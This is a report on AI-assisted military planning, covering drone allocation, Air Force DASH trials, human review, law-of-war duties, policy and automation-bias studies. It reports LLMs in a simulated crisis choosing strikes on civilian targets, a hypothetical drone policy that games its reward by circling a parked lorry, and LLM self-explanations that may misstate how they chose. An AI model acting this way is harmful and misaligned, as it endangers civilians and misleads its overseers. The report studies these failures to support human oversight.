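A central planner can find the best plan if it receives every drone's position and can send every drone its orders. When links are poor, the drones may have to divide the work among themselves. If each one flies to its nearest area, drones A and B both go to area 1 and no drone covers area 2.

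Engineers can avoid this with an auction. Each drone works out how many minutes it would lose by taking its second choice. A would lose two minutes (6 instead of 4) and B would lose seven (12 instead of 5), so B outbids A for area 1. C is the only bidder for area 3, and A then takes area 2. This produces the 19-minute plan with a few short messages. Larger groups need several rounds of bidding.

An auction still fails if a critical message is lost. Suppose C crashes after the auction and the news doesn't reach A. A continues to area 2, so area 3 stays uncovered. A broken link to B does no harm, because B flies to area 1 either way. Planners can look for plans like this, in which few orders depend on a message getting through.

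Drones' plans are more likely to conflict when the drones have received different updates. Each drone can compute a sensible plan from the information it has, but two of them can still end up over the same area.

### Planners that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software learns a planning method by practicing in a simulator, so engineers don't have to write one. The software tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring actions become more likely. After millions of simulated flights, the result is a policy, a formula that turns a situation into an action. Nearly all the computing happens before the mission, so a small chip on a drone can run the policy in a fraction of a second.

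However, the policy's quality depends on how realistic the simulator is. If simulated jammers never move, the policy has no training for one that does. A poorly chosen reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. If a drone earns a point for every minute with a vehicle in view, the highest-scoring policy may be to find a parked lorry and circle it until the battery runs low.

Specialised AI agents can still be better at tactics than LLMs. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports on a German research project that simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed maritime systems. Tactics written by LLMs usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents.

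### Written plans, from CADET to LLMs

Software that drafts battle plans is about 30 years old. Between 1996 and 2002, the US Army and DARPA paid for CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool. An officer gave it the units, the map and the main tasks. The software broke each task into smaller ones, assigned units, routes and times, and estimated losses and fuel use. As it added tasks, it used rules to predict the enemy's probable reaction and planned a response.

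In one test, nine officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing which plans came from CADET. Teams of four or five officers had spent about 16 person-hours on a typical manual plan. CADET needed less than two minutes of computing, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes checking and editing the result. The average grades for the manual and CADET plans were statistically indistinguishable. CADET later influenced RAID, a DARPA programme begun in 2004 to reason about an enemy in real time. The Army and the Marine Corps both adopted technology from RAID.

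CADET could only use tasks that programmers had described to it in advance. An LLM can read the commander's written intent, a patrol report and a list of available units, and draft a COA that nobody programmed. But it can also write a fluent plan that is physically impossible. One remedy is to have conventional software check each draft. If a draft sends a drone to two areas in turn, the software can calculate that the battery would run out four minutes before the drone got home, and return the draft to the LLM for correction.

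*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) places such drafts in a four-step planning process: analysing the mission, developing courses of action (COAs), analysing those COAs (for example in a wargame) and choosing one. The COAs depend on a separate forecast of what the enemy will do, and Park and colleagues warn that a plan built on a wrong forecast may fail. They propose a system that combines written rules with several kinds of trained model. There are few public tests of any complete system because of security restrictions.

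### What the Air Force trials measured

*AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports a general's praise for an AI tool in the war with Iran, but the most detailed public figures on machine planning come from US Air Force trials in Las Vegas. The first trials were called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for one narrow decision, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, tried it in a simulation. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 such decisions, according to *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (DefenseScoop, 2025).

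DASH-1, an Air Force experiment in April 2025, tested software for working out which actions were possible and permitted towards an object, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Battle managers ran one scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that with the software their average decision time was seven times shorter and they produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same rate of errors. Practice from the first run probably explains part of the gain but is unlikely to explain a factor of seven. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* explains that the Air Force wants a tool that drafts plans as a staff officer would and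 leaves the orders to commanders.

DASH-2, in July 2025, involved matching weapons to targets, a problem similar to drone assignment but with many more conditions. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that ran the trials, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from these figures that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. The two officers were probably timing different parts of the work.

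They also described the software's accuracy differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) calls it "on par with human performance" and adds that one fix would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90. The general told reporters that some of the machine's plans weren't viable. He described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather.

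Both accounts can be true. Suppose people and software each get 30 percent of their plans wrong. About one of three human plans would then be wrong, compared with three of ten machine plans. The officer has more errors to find among the machine plans despite the equal error rate, and a slightly wrong choice of sensor is easy to miss.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 percent were valid, each tool would have produced more than 1,800 invalid solutions, and each one takes a person time to check. The tools ranked their suggestions, so an officer might look at only the first few. The most useful figure would therefore be how often the top suggestions were valid, which none of these accounts includes.

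### The 97 percent result

In DASH-3 in September 2025, the software had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

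This was an impressive result for the best tool, but it wasn't a like-for-like comparison with a trained staff. Ohlund explained several of the reasons in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The organisers chose unfamiliar problems. Most participants had trained for air operations, and they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and jamming. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
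- The winning tool had carefully prepared data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents. The company behind this tool had standardised the figures and translated the written passages so that its software could use them, while people had to remember the contents under pressure.
- The 97 percent belongs to the best of six companies' tools, while the 48 percent covers the human plans as a group.
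- Generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. None of the six tools was ready for operational use.

Picking the best of several tools inflates the winner's score a little. If six equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, the top scorer would typically reach about 93 percent by luck. An effect that size can't explain a 49-point gap, but it is a reason to expect slightly less than 97 percent in a repeat.

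The other 12 steps are a bigger concern. If each of the 13 steps went right 97 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors. People would catch some of the errors between steps if they had time to check.

The organisers also added the weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, because the simulation couldn't fully include it. This made DASH-3 a weak test of whether developers had fixed the subtle weather errors that the general gave as an example of what went wrong in DASH-2. CADET's judges didn't know which plans came from software, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions a similar precaution in DASH-3.

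Even so, the people who used the tools mostly liked them. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. In the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026), Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said the tools were "not perfect" but that operators considered them better than their current methods. A busy staff would benefit from getting an editable draft in under a minute, even if one plan in five needed serious work.

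### Joining the tools together

In May 2026, a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), joined the three DASH functions into one sequence. The software listed possible actions, matched forces to them and built COAs around the matches. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes an "orchestrator", a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passed data between different companies' tools. The orchestrator lets the Air Force replace one tool without rebuilding the rest, but it also lets a mistake in the first list pass through two more tools before an officer reads the result.

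One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier, and could finish five or six with the tool. By then, the team also had another week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" matched the earlier trials. He mentioned speed and the number of options but gave no error rate.

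Most of these tests measured how fast people and software could plan from a new request. Only some required changes to existing plans, such as a DASH-3 problem that involved rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. A later DASH came closer to dynamic replanning. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that its scenarios included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, and a photograph in the U.S. Air Force article of the same title dates the event to July 2026. The official account gives no performance figures. Ohlund said that future trials would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which will make it harder to score a plan as simply viable or not.

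None of the published figures measures how the tools perform when an opponent has jammed their links or planted false tracks. The tools would probably be just as fast, since a planner can process bad data as quickly as good data, but the 97 percent figure might be lower.

### How LLMs chose targets in a simulated crisis

A viable plan can still be unlawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three LLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) chose targets over a long series of decisions. Newer models have since replaced them.

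In each run, one model played six invented countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending a message to bombing a hospital. The model then received a summary of what had happened and chose again, so the test was a crude form of replanning. Each model played 30 runs.

| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
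|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | About 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | About 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

A run contained up to 252 choices (6 × 14 × 3). All three models mostly avoided civilian strikes, whereas choosing at random from the menu would have produced about 42 per run. But deliberately attacking a purely civilian target is unlawful no matter how many of the other choices are lawful, and even the best model did so in one run out of six.

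Harm grew over time, which is the finding that matters most for replanning. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from striking each civilian or dual-use target, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A safety test that covers only a model's first plan could therefore miss its worst behaviour.

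The design probably biased the models towards violence, because half of the available actions were strikes. Drinkall acknowledges this, and also that there were no human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better. The models were ordinary commercial versions, and nobody reviewed their choices. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how a current military system would behave. They are better evidence that the choice of model matters, because LLaMA 3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini 2.5. This was the only statistically clear difference in civilian strike counts.

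### Plans that change too often

Software that can replan in seconds can replan too often. Production planners call this problem nervousness, which occurs in factories when small changes in orders keep rearranging the schedule.

Return to the two remaining drones, with B on its way to area 1. Suppose areas 2 and 3 lie in opposite directions from A. A vehicle is parked in area 2, and the recognition software keeps changing its label between "lorry" and "rocket launcher". The value of area 2 is 6 with the first label and 10 with the second, and the planner runs every minute:

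1. At the start, the label is "lorry". Area 3 scores 10 − 9 = 1 for A and area 2 scores 6 − 6 = 0, so A flies towards area 3.
2. A minute later, the label is "rocket launcher". Area 3 is now 8 minutes away and scores 2. Area 2 is 7 minutes away and scores 3, so A turns round.
3. After another minute, A is back where it started and the label is "lorry" again, so A turns towards area 3.

Each of these decisions is the best available at the time, but A will fly back and forth until its battery runs out, without reaching either area.

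The usual remedy is to switch plans only when the new one is better by a set margin. If the margin is two points, A ignores the one-point gain in the second step and carries on to area 3. If area 2's value rose to 12, the gain would be three points and A would still turn. The margin also makes the planner ignore some real improvements. Engineers can instead freeze the next few minutes of the plan, or require the new label to persist for several reports before the planner uses it.

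Frequent changes do even more harm when people have to carry them out. If a unit needs 15 minutes to receive an order, understand it and start moving, a planner that issues a new version every five minutes will have about three versions in circulation. The artillery may be working from one that keeps a stretch of airspace empty, while a drone crew follows another that routes its drone through that airspace. An opponent can exploit this with a few cheap decoys that keep appearing and disappearing, since the resulting changes of plan could cause more confusion than any one false detection.

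### Optimising the wrong thing

A stable planner can still optimise for the wrong objective. Suppose ten lorries have to take medical supplies to a field hospital. The fast road takes 60 minutes and the slow one 80, and each has a 10 percent chance of being blocked, independently of the other. Software that minimises average travel time will send all ten by the fast road, with a 10 percent chance that nothing arrives. Sending five by each road raises the average to 70 minutes but cuts the chance that nothing arrives to 1 percent.

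If half the supplies would keep the hospital running, nearly any commander would split the convoy. The software will send it all down one road, however often or quickly it replans, because nobody specified that some of the supplies must get through. The single-road plan also looks better on the screen, because the display shows the number that the software minimised.

An officer can at least read a conventional planner's objective, but an LLM that drafts courses of action has no written objective to inspect. Its priorities come from its training and the wording of the request. Drinkall found that two models given the same request can weigh civilian harm quite differently. An officer can ask the LLM to explain its priorities, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the LLM actually chose.

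As a safeguard, the software can show the second-best plan and what would make it the best one. For the two drones, the display could read, "Send A to area 3, unless area 2 is worth more than 7." The officer may have no time to check the arithmetic, but she can probably judge whether area 2 matters that much.

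## What meaningful human review requires

An officer who reads "Send A to area 3, unless area 2 is worth more than 7" can review the plan, because she may know something about area 2 that isn't in the software's data. If the display showed only "Send A to area 3" and an "Approve" button, she could approve the plan without reviewing it.

Meaningful human review is a check by a person who has the time, evidence, competence and authority to detect an error and stop the action. People often use other words as if they meant the same thing:

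- Formal approval is the act of authorising something, such as signing an order. It counts as approval whether or not the person checked anything.
- Supervision is the job of a human on the loop, who can watch over 20 drones without examining any single decision.
- Control means being able to determine what a system does. A pilot still has control of a drone while steering it towards the wrong lorry.
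- Judgement means weighing things that have no agreed measure, such as whether a delay is worth a risk. A commander can do this months in advance, when writing the rules of engagement.

These differences matter because people want humans involved in attacks for different reasons. Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. A signature may help establish who was responsible, but it improves safety only if the person who signed could have noticed a mistake.

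Davidovic also proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgement should be among the first things anyone would mention when explaining why a force hit one target and not another. An officer who approved whatever appeared on the screen would hardly feature in that explanation.

### Five conditions

The reviewer needs enough time for the particular check. Comparing a fuel estimate with the size of a tank takes seconds, while finding out who lives in a house can take days.

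She also needs evidence that the system under review did not produce. If she checks the label "rocket launcher" against a summary written by the same software, the two will match even if both are wrong. The original video is better, and a patrol's report is better still. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all read the same file. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis of the strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, notes that US doctrine puts a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process. But it also notes that a legal review based on the same outdated data would not have exposed the error.

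A competent reviewer can recognise the system's errors. This is simplest for recognition software, because a trained analyst can compare the label with the sensor data. Pfaff points out that nobody can check a plan this way, because nobody knows in advance whether it will work. Even the result doesn't show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan may fail and one based on a coincidence in the data may succeed. The reviewer therefore has to check what went into the plan, the limits it stays within and what it leaves out.

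Reviewers can easily miss options that the software left out. Drinkall distinguishes software that clarifies a commander's picture of events from software that suggests courses of action and so reshapes the decision itself. If a tool lists three ways to attack a vehicle, an officer may compare them carefully and never consider keeping a drone overhead for another hour instead.

The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse, including when she has doubts but can't prove an error. If she has to justify every refusal to a general but never an approval, she will probably approve some recommendations she doubts.

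Finally, refusal must have a real chance of changing the outcome. Suppose the software keeps sending a rejected strike to other officers until one approves it or five have refused. If each officer independently refuses 80 percent of the time, the chance that one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Every officer may review the strike conscientiously, but this procedure makes each refusal much less likely to prevent it.

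### Three decisions

The table applies the conditions to three invented cases. In each, the reviewer is competent and has the authority to refuse.

| | Rerouting a convoy | Approving a target in 20 seconds | Setting limits before a drone loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 minutes | 20 seconds | An hour before take-off |
| Outside evidence | A call to engineers about a bridge | Usually none | Maps, patrol reports, traffic counts |
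| Errors she could find | A weak bridge, a clinic on the road | A person walking into the picture | An area or time limit that is too wide |
| Effect of refusal | The convoy waits or keeps its old route | The force holds fire | The drone stays on the ground |

The reroute comfortably meets the conditions. If the officer misses something, she can still radio the convoy and turn it round. But the review could fail if the software sent out the new route automatically unless she objected within 15 minutes, because on a busy morning the route might go out without anyone looking at it.

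If the officer has twenty seconds to judge a target and spends five reading the label and location and ten watching a video clip, she has five left to decide. She can't send a second drone or call a patrol in that time. She can answer a narrow question, such as whether anyone has come near the vehicle since the last check, but she can't establish whether the vehicle is a launcher.

Whether a 20-second human check counts as meaningful review depends on what happened before it. Twenty seconds may be enough for a last look if analysts have already spent two hours confirming from several sources that a vehicle is a launcher. But if the software found the vehicle only a minute ago, the 20-second check is the only human review.

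Waiting can also kill people, for example when a missile is approaching a ship. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. To allow for sudden attacks, it exempts certain supervised systems that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board. The exemption covers only systems that target equipment, such as an incoming missile, and not people.

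### Limits set in advance

In the third case, the officer has plenty of time but can't see what the drone will see. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that using machines this way can still be responsible. They think the popular phrase "meaningful human control" assumes that people will micromanage machines with little autonomy. They prefer mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress, while subordinates decide how to carry out the mission.

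If the link fails, the commander can no longer monitor the drone, so control depends entirely on the rules and constraints it was given. Controlling a machine this way is harder than controlling a lieutenant. A lieutenant who finds launchers parked beside a clinic would probably realise that the commander might not want an attack, even if nobody had mentioned clinics. A drone may not realise this. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate some principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines.

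The officer can at least estimate how much risk the limits allow. Suppose the drone may attack any launcher it finds within 20 square kilometres during ten minutes. If five civilian vehicles pass through and the software mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for launchers, it will make an average of one such mistake every 20 flights. If she instead allows 100 square kilometres and an hour, which is five times the area and six times the time, about 150 civilian vehicles would pass through and the average would rise to 1.5 mistakes per flight. She can reject the second set of limits even though she can't review the individual identifications. Her estimate is only useful if someone has counted the traffic and measured the error rate in similar conditions.

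Under the 2023 directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it has to stop.

Under the other rule, an officer who selects a particular formation of tanks has selected a "specific target group", but one who selects a type of tank has not. A drone with permission to attack "any launcher" would therefore be an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if a person had drawn the box on the map.

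### How much a team can check

If *n* reviewers receive *r* items an hour, each item can get at most 60*n*/*r* minutes of one person's attention. Three reviewers who receive 30 items an hour have at most 6 minutes for each, or 36 seconds if faster software raises the number to 300. Requiring two reviewers to check every item would halve both figures.

This is an upper limit, because reviewers also take breaks, answer questions and hand over to the next shift. Items tend to arrive in clusters. If ten of the 30 arrive within five minutes and none can wait, the three reviewers have a combined 15 minutes to review them, or 90 seconds per item.

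In the Air Force trials, one tool could produce 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking each solution for one minute would take 100 hours of work, so a staff would need 100 reviewers to keep up.

One reviewer could check the top choice for each of the 20 problems in an hour, at three minutes each. But she would see only one solution in 300, chosen by the software's ranking. If the software ranked solutions by speed, she might never see a slightly slower plan that kept the convoy out of a village.

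There are options in between:

- She could ask for the best plan under each of three priorities, such as speed, fuel and distance from civilians. Checking these 60 plans for three minutes each would take three hours.
- She could also check a random sample of 100 solutions for a minute each. If 30 were invalid, the share for all 6,000 would probably be between 21 and 39 percent. This would help a force decide whether to use the tool, but it wouldn't show whether today's top choice is a good one.

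### The errors that remain

The rate of undetected errors is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss 20 percent of those, 2 percent of all recommendations are undetected errors.

If the software produces ten times as many recommendations with the same error rate and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have a tenth of the time for each recommendation and might miss 60 percent of the errors. That would leave 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 600 undetected errors, 30 times as many as before.

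A more accurate machine can lead to more undetected errors if people trust it more. Suppose a machine's error rate is 10 percent and reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, so the rate of undetected errors is 2 percent. If the machine's error rate falls to 5 percent but reviewers now miss half of the errors, the undetected rate rises to 2.5 percent. Such overreliance is called automation bias.

More time helps a reviewer catch only the errors that she could detect from the evidence she has. Suppose 100 recommendations are wrong, 60 because the software misread an image and 40 because it used an outdated database entry. A reviewer who sees only the video catches 80 percent of the misread images and none of the database errors, so she misses 12 + 40 = 52 errors. The table compares two improvements.

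| | Misread images missed | Database errors missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| More time with the same video | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| A recent photograph, but no extra time | 12 | 20 | 32 |

These numbers are invented, but a force can measure its own by running an exercise that includes recommendations it knows are wrong. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, they miss 30 percent. The exercise should also count the correct recommendations they refuse, since a reviewer who refused everything would miss no errors but would be useless.

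### When speed leaves more time for review

Faster software can improve review by taking over other work. Suppose a staff has 30 minutes to prepare a decision and spends 25 of them gathering data, which leaves 5 for checking. Software then cuts the gathering to 5 minutes. What happens to the checking depends on the new deadline:

- If the deadline stays at 30 minutes, the staff has 25 minutes for checking.
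- If it drops to 10 minutes, the staff still has 5.
- If it drops to 6 minutes, the staff has 1.

The potential gain is large. Maven's first head estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. If so, they had about 14 minutes for analysis in an eight-hour shift, and halving the time spent on gathering would free almost four hours.

A force can also use the savings to cut staff. If it goes from ten reviewers and 20 items an hour to two reviewers and 40 items an hour, the maximum time per item falls from 30 minutes to 3. An exercise in which 20 people match the output of 2,000 therefore shows a large gain in efficiency, but the same change could weaken review, depending on what the other 1,980 people were doing.

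Reviewers are more likely to spend saved time on checking when the procedure protects that time. A force could set a minimum checking time for each strike, limit the number of items per reviewer, and treat any strike that nobody has reviewed as refused. If three reviewers each spent at least three minutes per strike, the team could check at most 60 strikes an hour, and any others would have to wait.

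This will let some targets escape, and a few of those may attack the force's own troops. But Pfaff argues that the advantage in war comes from adapting faster than the enemy, not simply from deciding faster. A force that never has time to learn that its software is mislabelling lorries will adapt slowly, however quickly it approves strikes.

### What the law of war requires

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

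The law of war places duties on people, whatever tools they use, so it covers attacks that begin with a software recommendation. It is therefore broader than most of the newer rules on autonomous weapons.

It is less clear how much review the law requires, since it sets no minimum time. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available and on the conditions. Twenty seconds might be all that is feasible when a launcher is about to fire, but it would be very hard to defend for a building that has stood in the same place for years. Commanders could also design a process too fast for long checks, then say that only a short check was feasible. The duty of constant care may address this, because it applies during planning as well as at approval.

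The United States treats an attack as lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. If the attacker relied on a label produced by software, the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to do so without checking the label. An American service member who negligently fails to carry out a known duty can face a dereliction charge, even without intending to hit civilians. Prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person, which could be difficult if a dozen people had each relied on the same database.

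### What US policy covers

According to Lawfare, Directive 3000.09 sets out which weapons need an extra senior review, though many people wrongly believe it bans certain weapons. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. These requirements could give a reviewer better evidence, but the general policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify how long the reviewer should have or what evidence they should see.

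The 2023 text also excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", which on an ordinary reading leaves out software that only recommends targets. Even for weapons, it allows software to identify possible targets, point them out and rank the ones an operator has selected, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection. An operator could satisfy this wording by clicking on the only object the software has highlighted, without meaningful review.

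The rules may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, concerned that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgement. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". That question goes beyond the scope of the 2023 text.

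Congress may extend the requirement for human judgement to planning software. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without such judgement. The bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

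In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the contract term on the use of force restricted fully autonomous lethal weapons. It apparently would not have covered software that recommends a target to a person.

### The international talks

Other countries use different phrases, none of which by itself specifies what a reviewer should check. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. It also reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

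The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) process covers more than weapons. Its expert commission's report addresses military AI systems, including decision support, from design to use. It warns of a "potential erosion of human judgment in decisions around the use of force", as quoted by Davidovic. However, the report's advice is not binding on states.

The United Nations talks on conventional weapons could produce binding rules, but they deal with lethal autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues report that the expert group in these talks has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's draft says this is needed for the weapons' use and effects to comply with international law. According to Davidovic, agreement is growing that people can exercise this judgement before deployment, which leaves room for autonomous weapons.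 The third case above, in which an officer sets limits before take-off, might therefore qualify.

Davidovic doubts that early judgement is enough when LLM agents fuse the data. Such an agent can break a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorder them as events unfold, until neither the commander's intent nor the developer's explains the result. Watching the agent in real time would probably require another AI system, and someone would then have to check that system's interpretations. Davidovic leaves open whether that would be enough. The answer may depend on the task, since a person could check an agent's choice of road far more easily than its reading of a hundred intercepted messages.

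The talks reached a decision point in November 2026, at a five-day review conference in Geneva. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account that favours a treaty, reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

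On 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They did not decide what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding. Because the talks work by consensus, a single state can still block any binding rule.

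## How people respond to machine recommendations

A rule that requires human judgement only works if people judge the software's output well. They can err through automation bias, which means relying on the output more than its reliability warrants, or through algorithm aversion, which means relying on it less than its reliability warrants.

Both definitions compare what a person does with how often the machine is right. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles as launchers or lorries and gets 90 right, while an officer who studies the same video gets 70 right. If she can't tell which labels are wrong, she does best to accept all 100, because overruling 20 at random would correct about two errors and create about 18 new ones. Accepting the ten wrong labels isn't automation bias in this case. Ignoring the software altogether would be algorithm aversion. But if the enemy brought in new camouflage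 netting and the software got only 60 right, accepting every label would be automation bias, even though her behaviour hadn't changed.

An officer makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation, such as accepting the label "rocket launcher" for a lorry full of pipes. She makes an error of omission when she misses something the software did not flag, such as a real launcher in a part of the image she never looked at. Researchers can measure errors of commission by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Errors of omission are harder to study, though they may matter more in surveillance, where an analyst has thousands of unflagged images and no prompt to open any of them.

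### The nine-country study

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds in which some features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

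In most rounds, the participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could switch their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence in people who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to recognise its limits.

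These rates don't measure automation bias directly, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. When participants with low confidence in their own ability switched from wrong to right or from right to wrong, the share of switches that improved the answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a small course bonus. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

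The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

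On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted figures account for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, sex and age. They are about twice as high as the unadjusted ones mainly because they exclude the rounds with correct advice, where nobody could be misled. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

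The last row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion and conclude that the two groups were equally averse. But about half of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and the 229 cases of "aversion" would be nearly 90 percent of those. Cadets who got 77 percent right in practice are unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. The count probably includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right, so there was no reason to switch.

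The study's results for future officers are encouraging, but they don't show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the task than the public, whose practice score was barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference in skill, but five rounds are a rough measure of it. AI background didn't predict errors once the researchers had accounted for which group a person belonged to, which counts somewhat against the theory that knowing more about AI protects people from them.

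The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people learned about AI in between. The experiment did not measure errors of omission. The participants were not serving officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

### Evidence from other fields

Civilian studies differ on how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments with AI that explains its recommendations, and reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not.

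Much of the disagreement may come from who took part. Five of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias, and all four studies without bias did the same. (The breakdown adds up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.)

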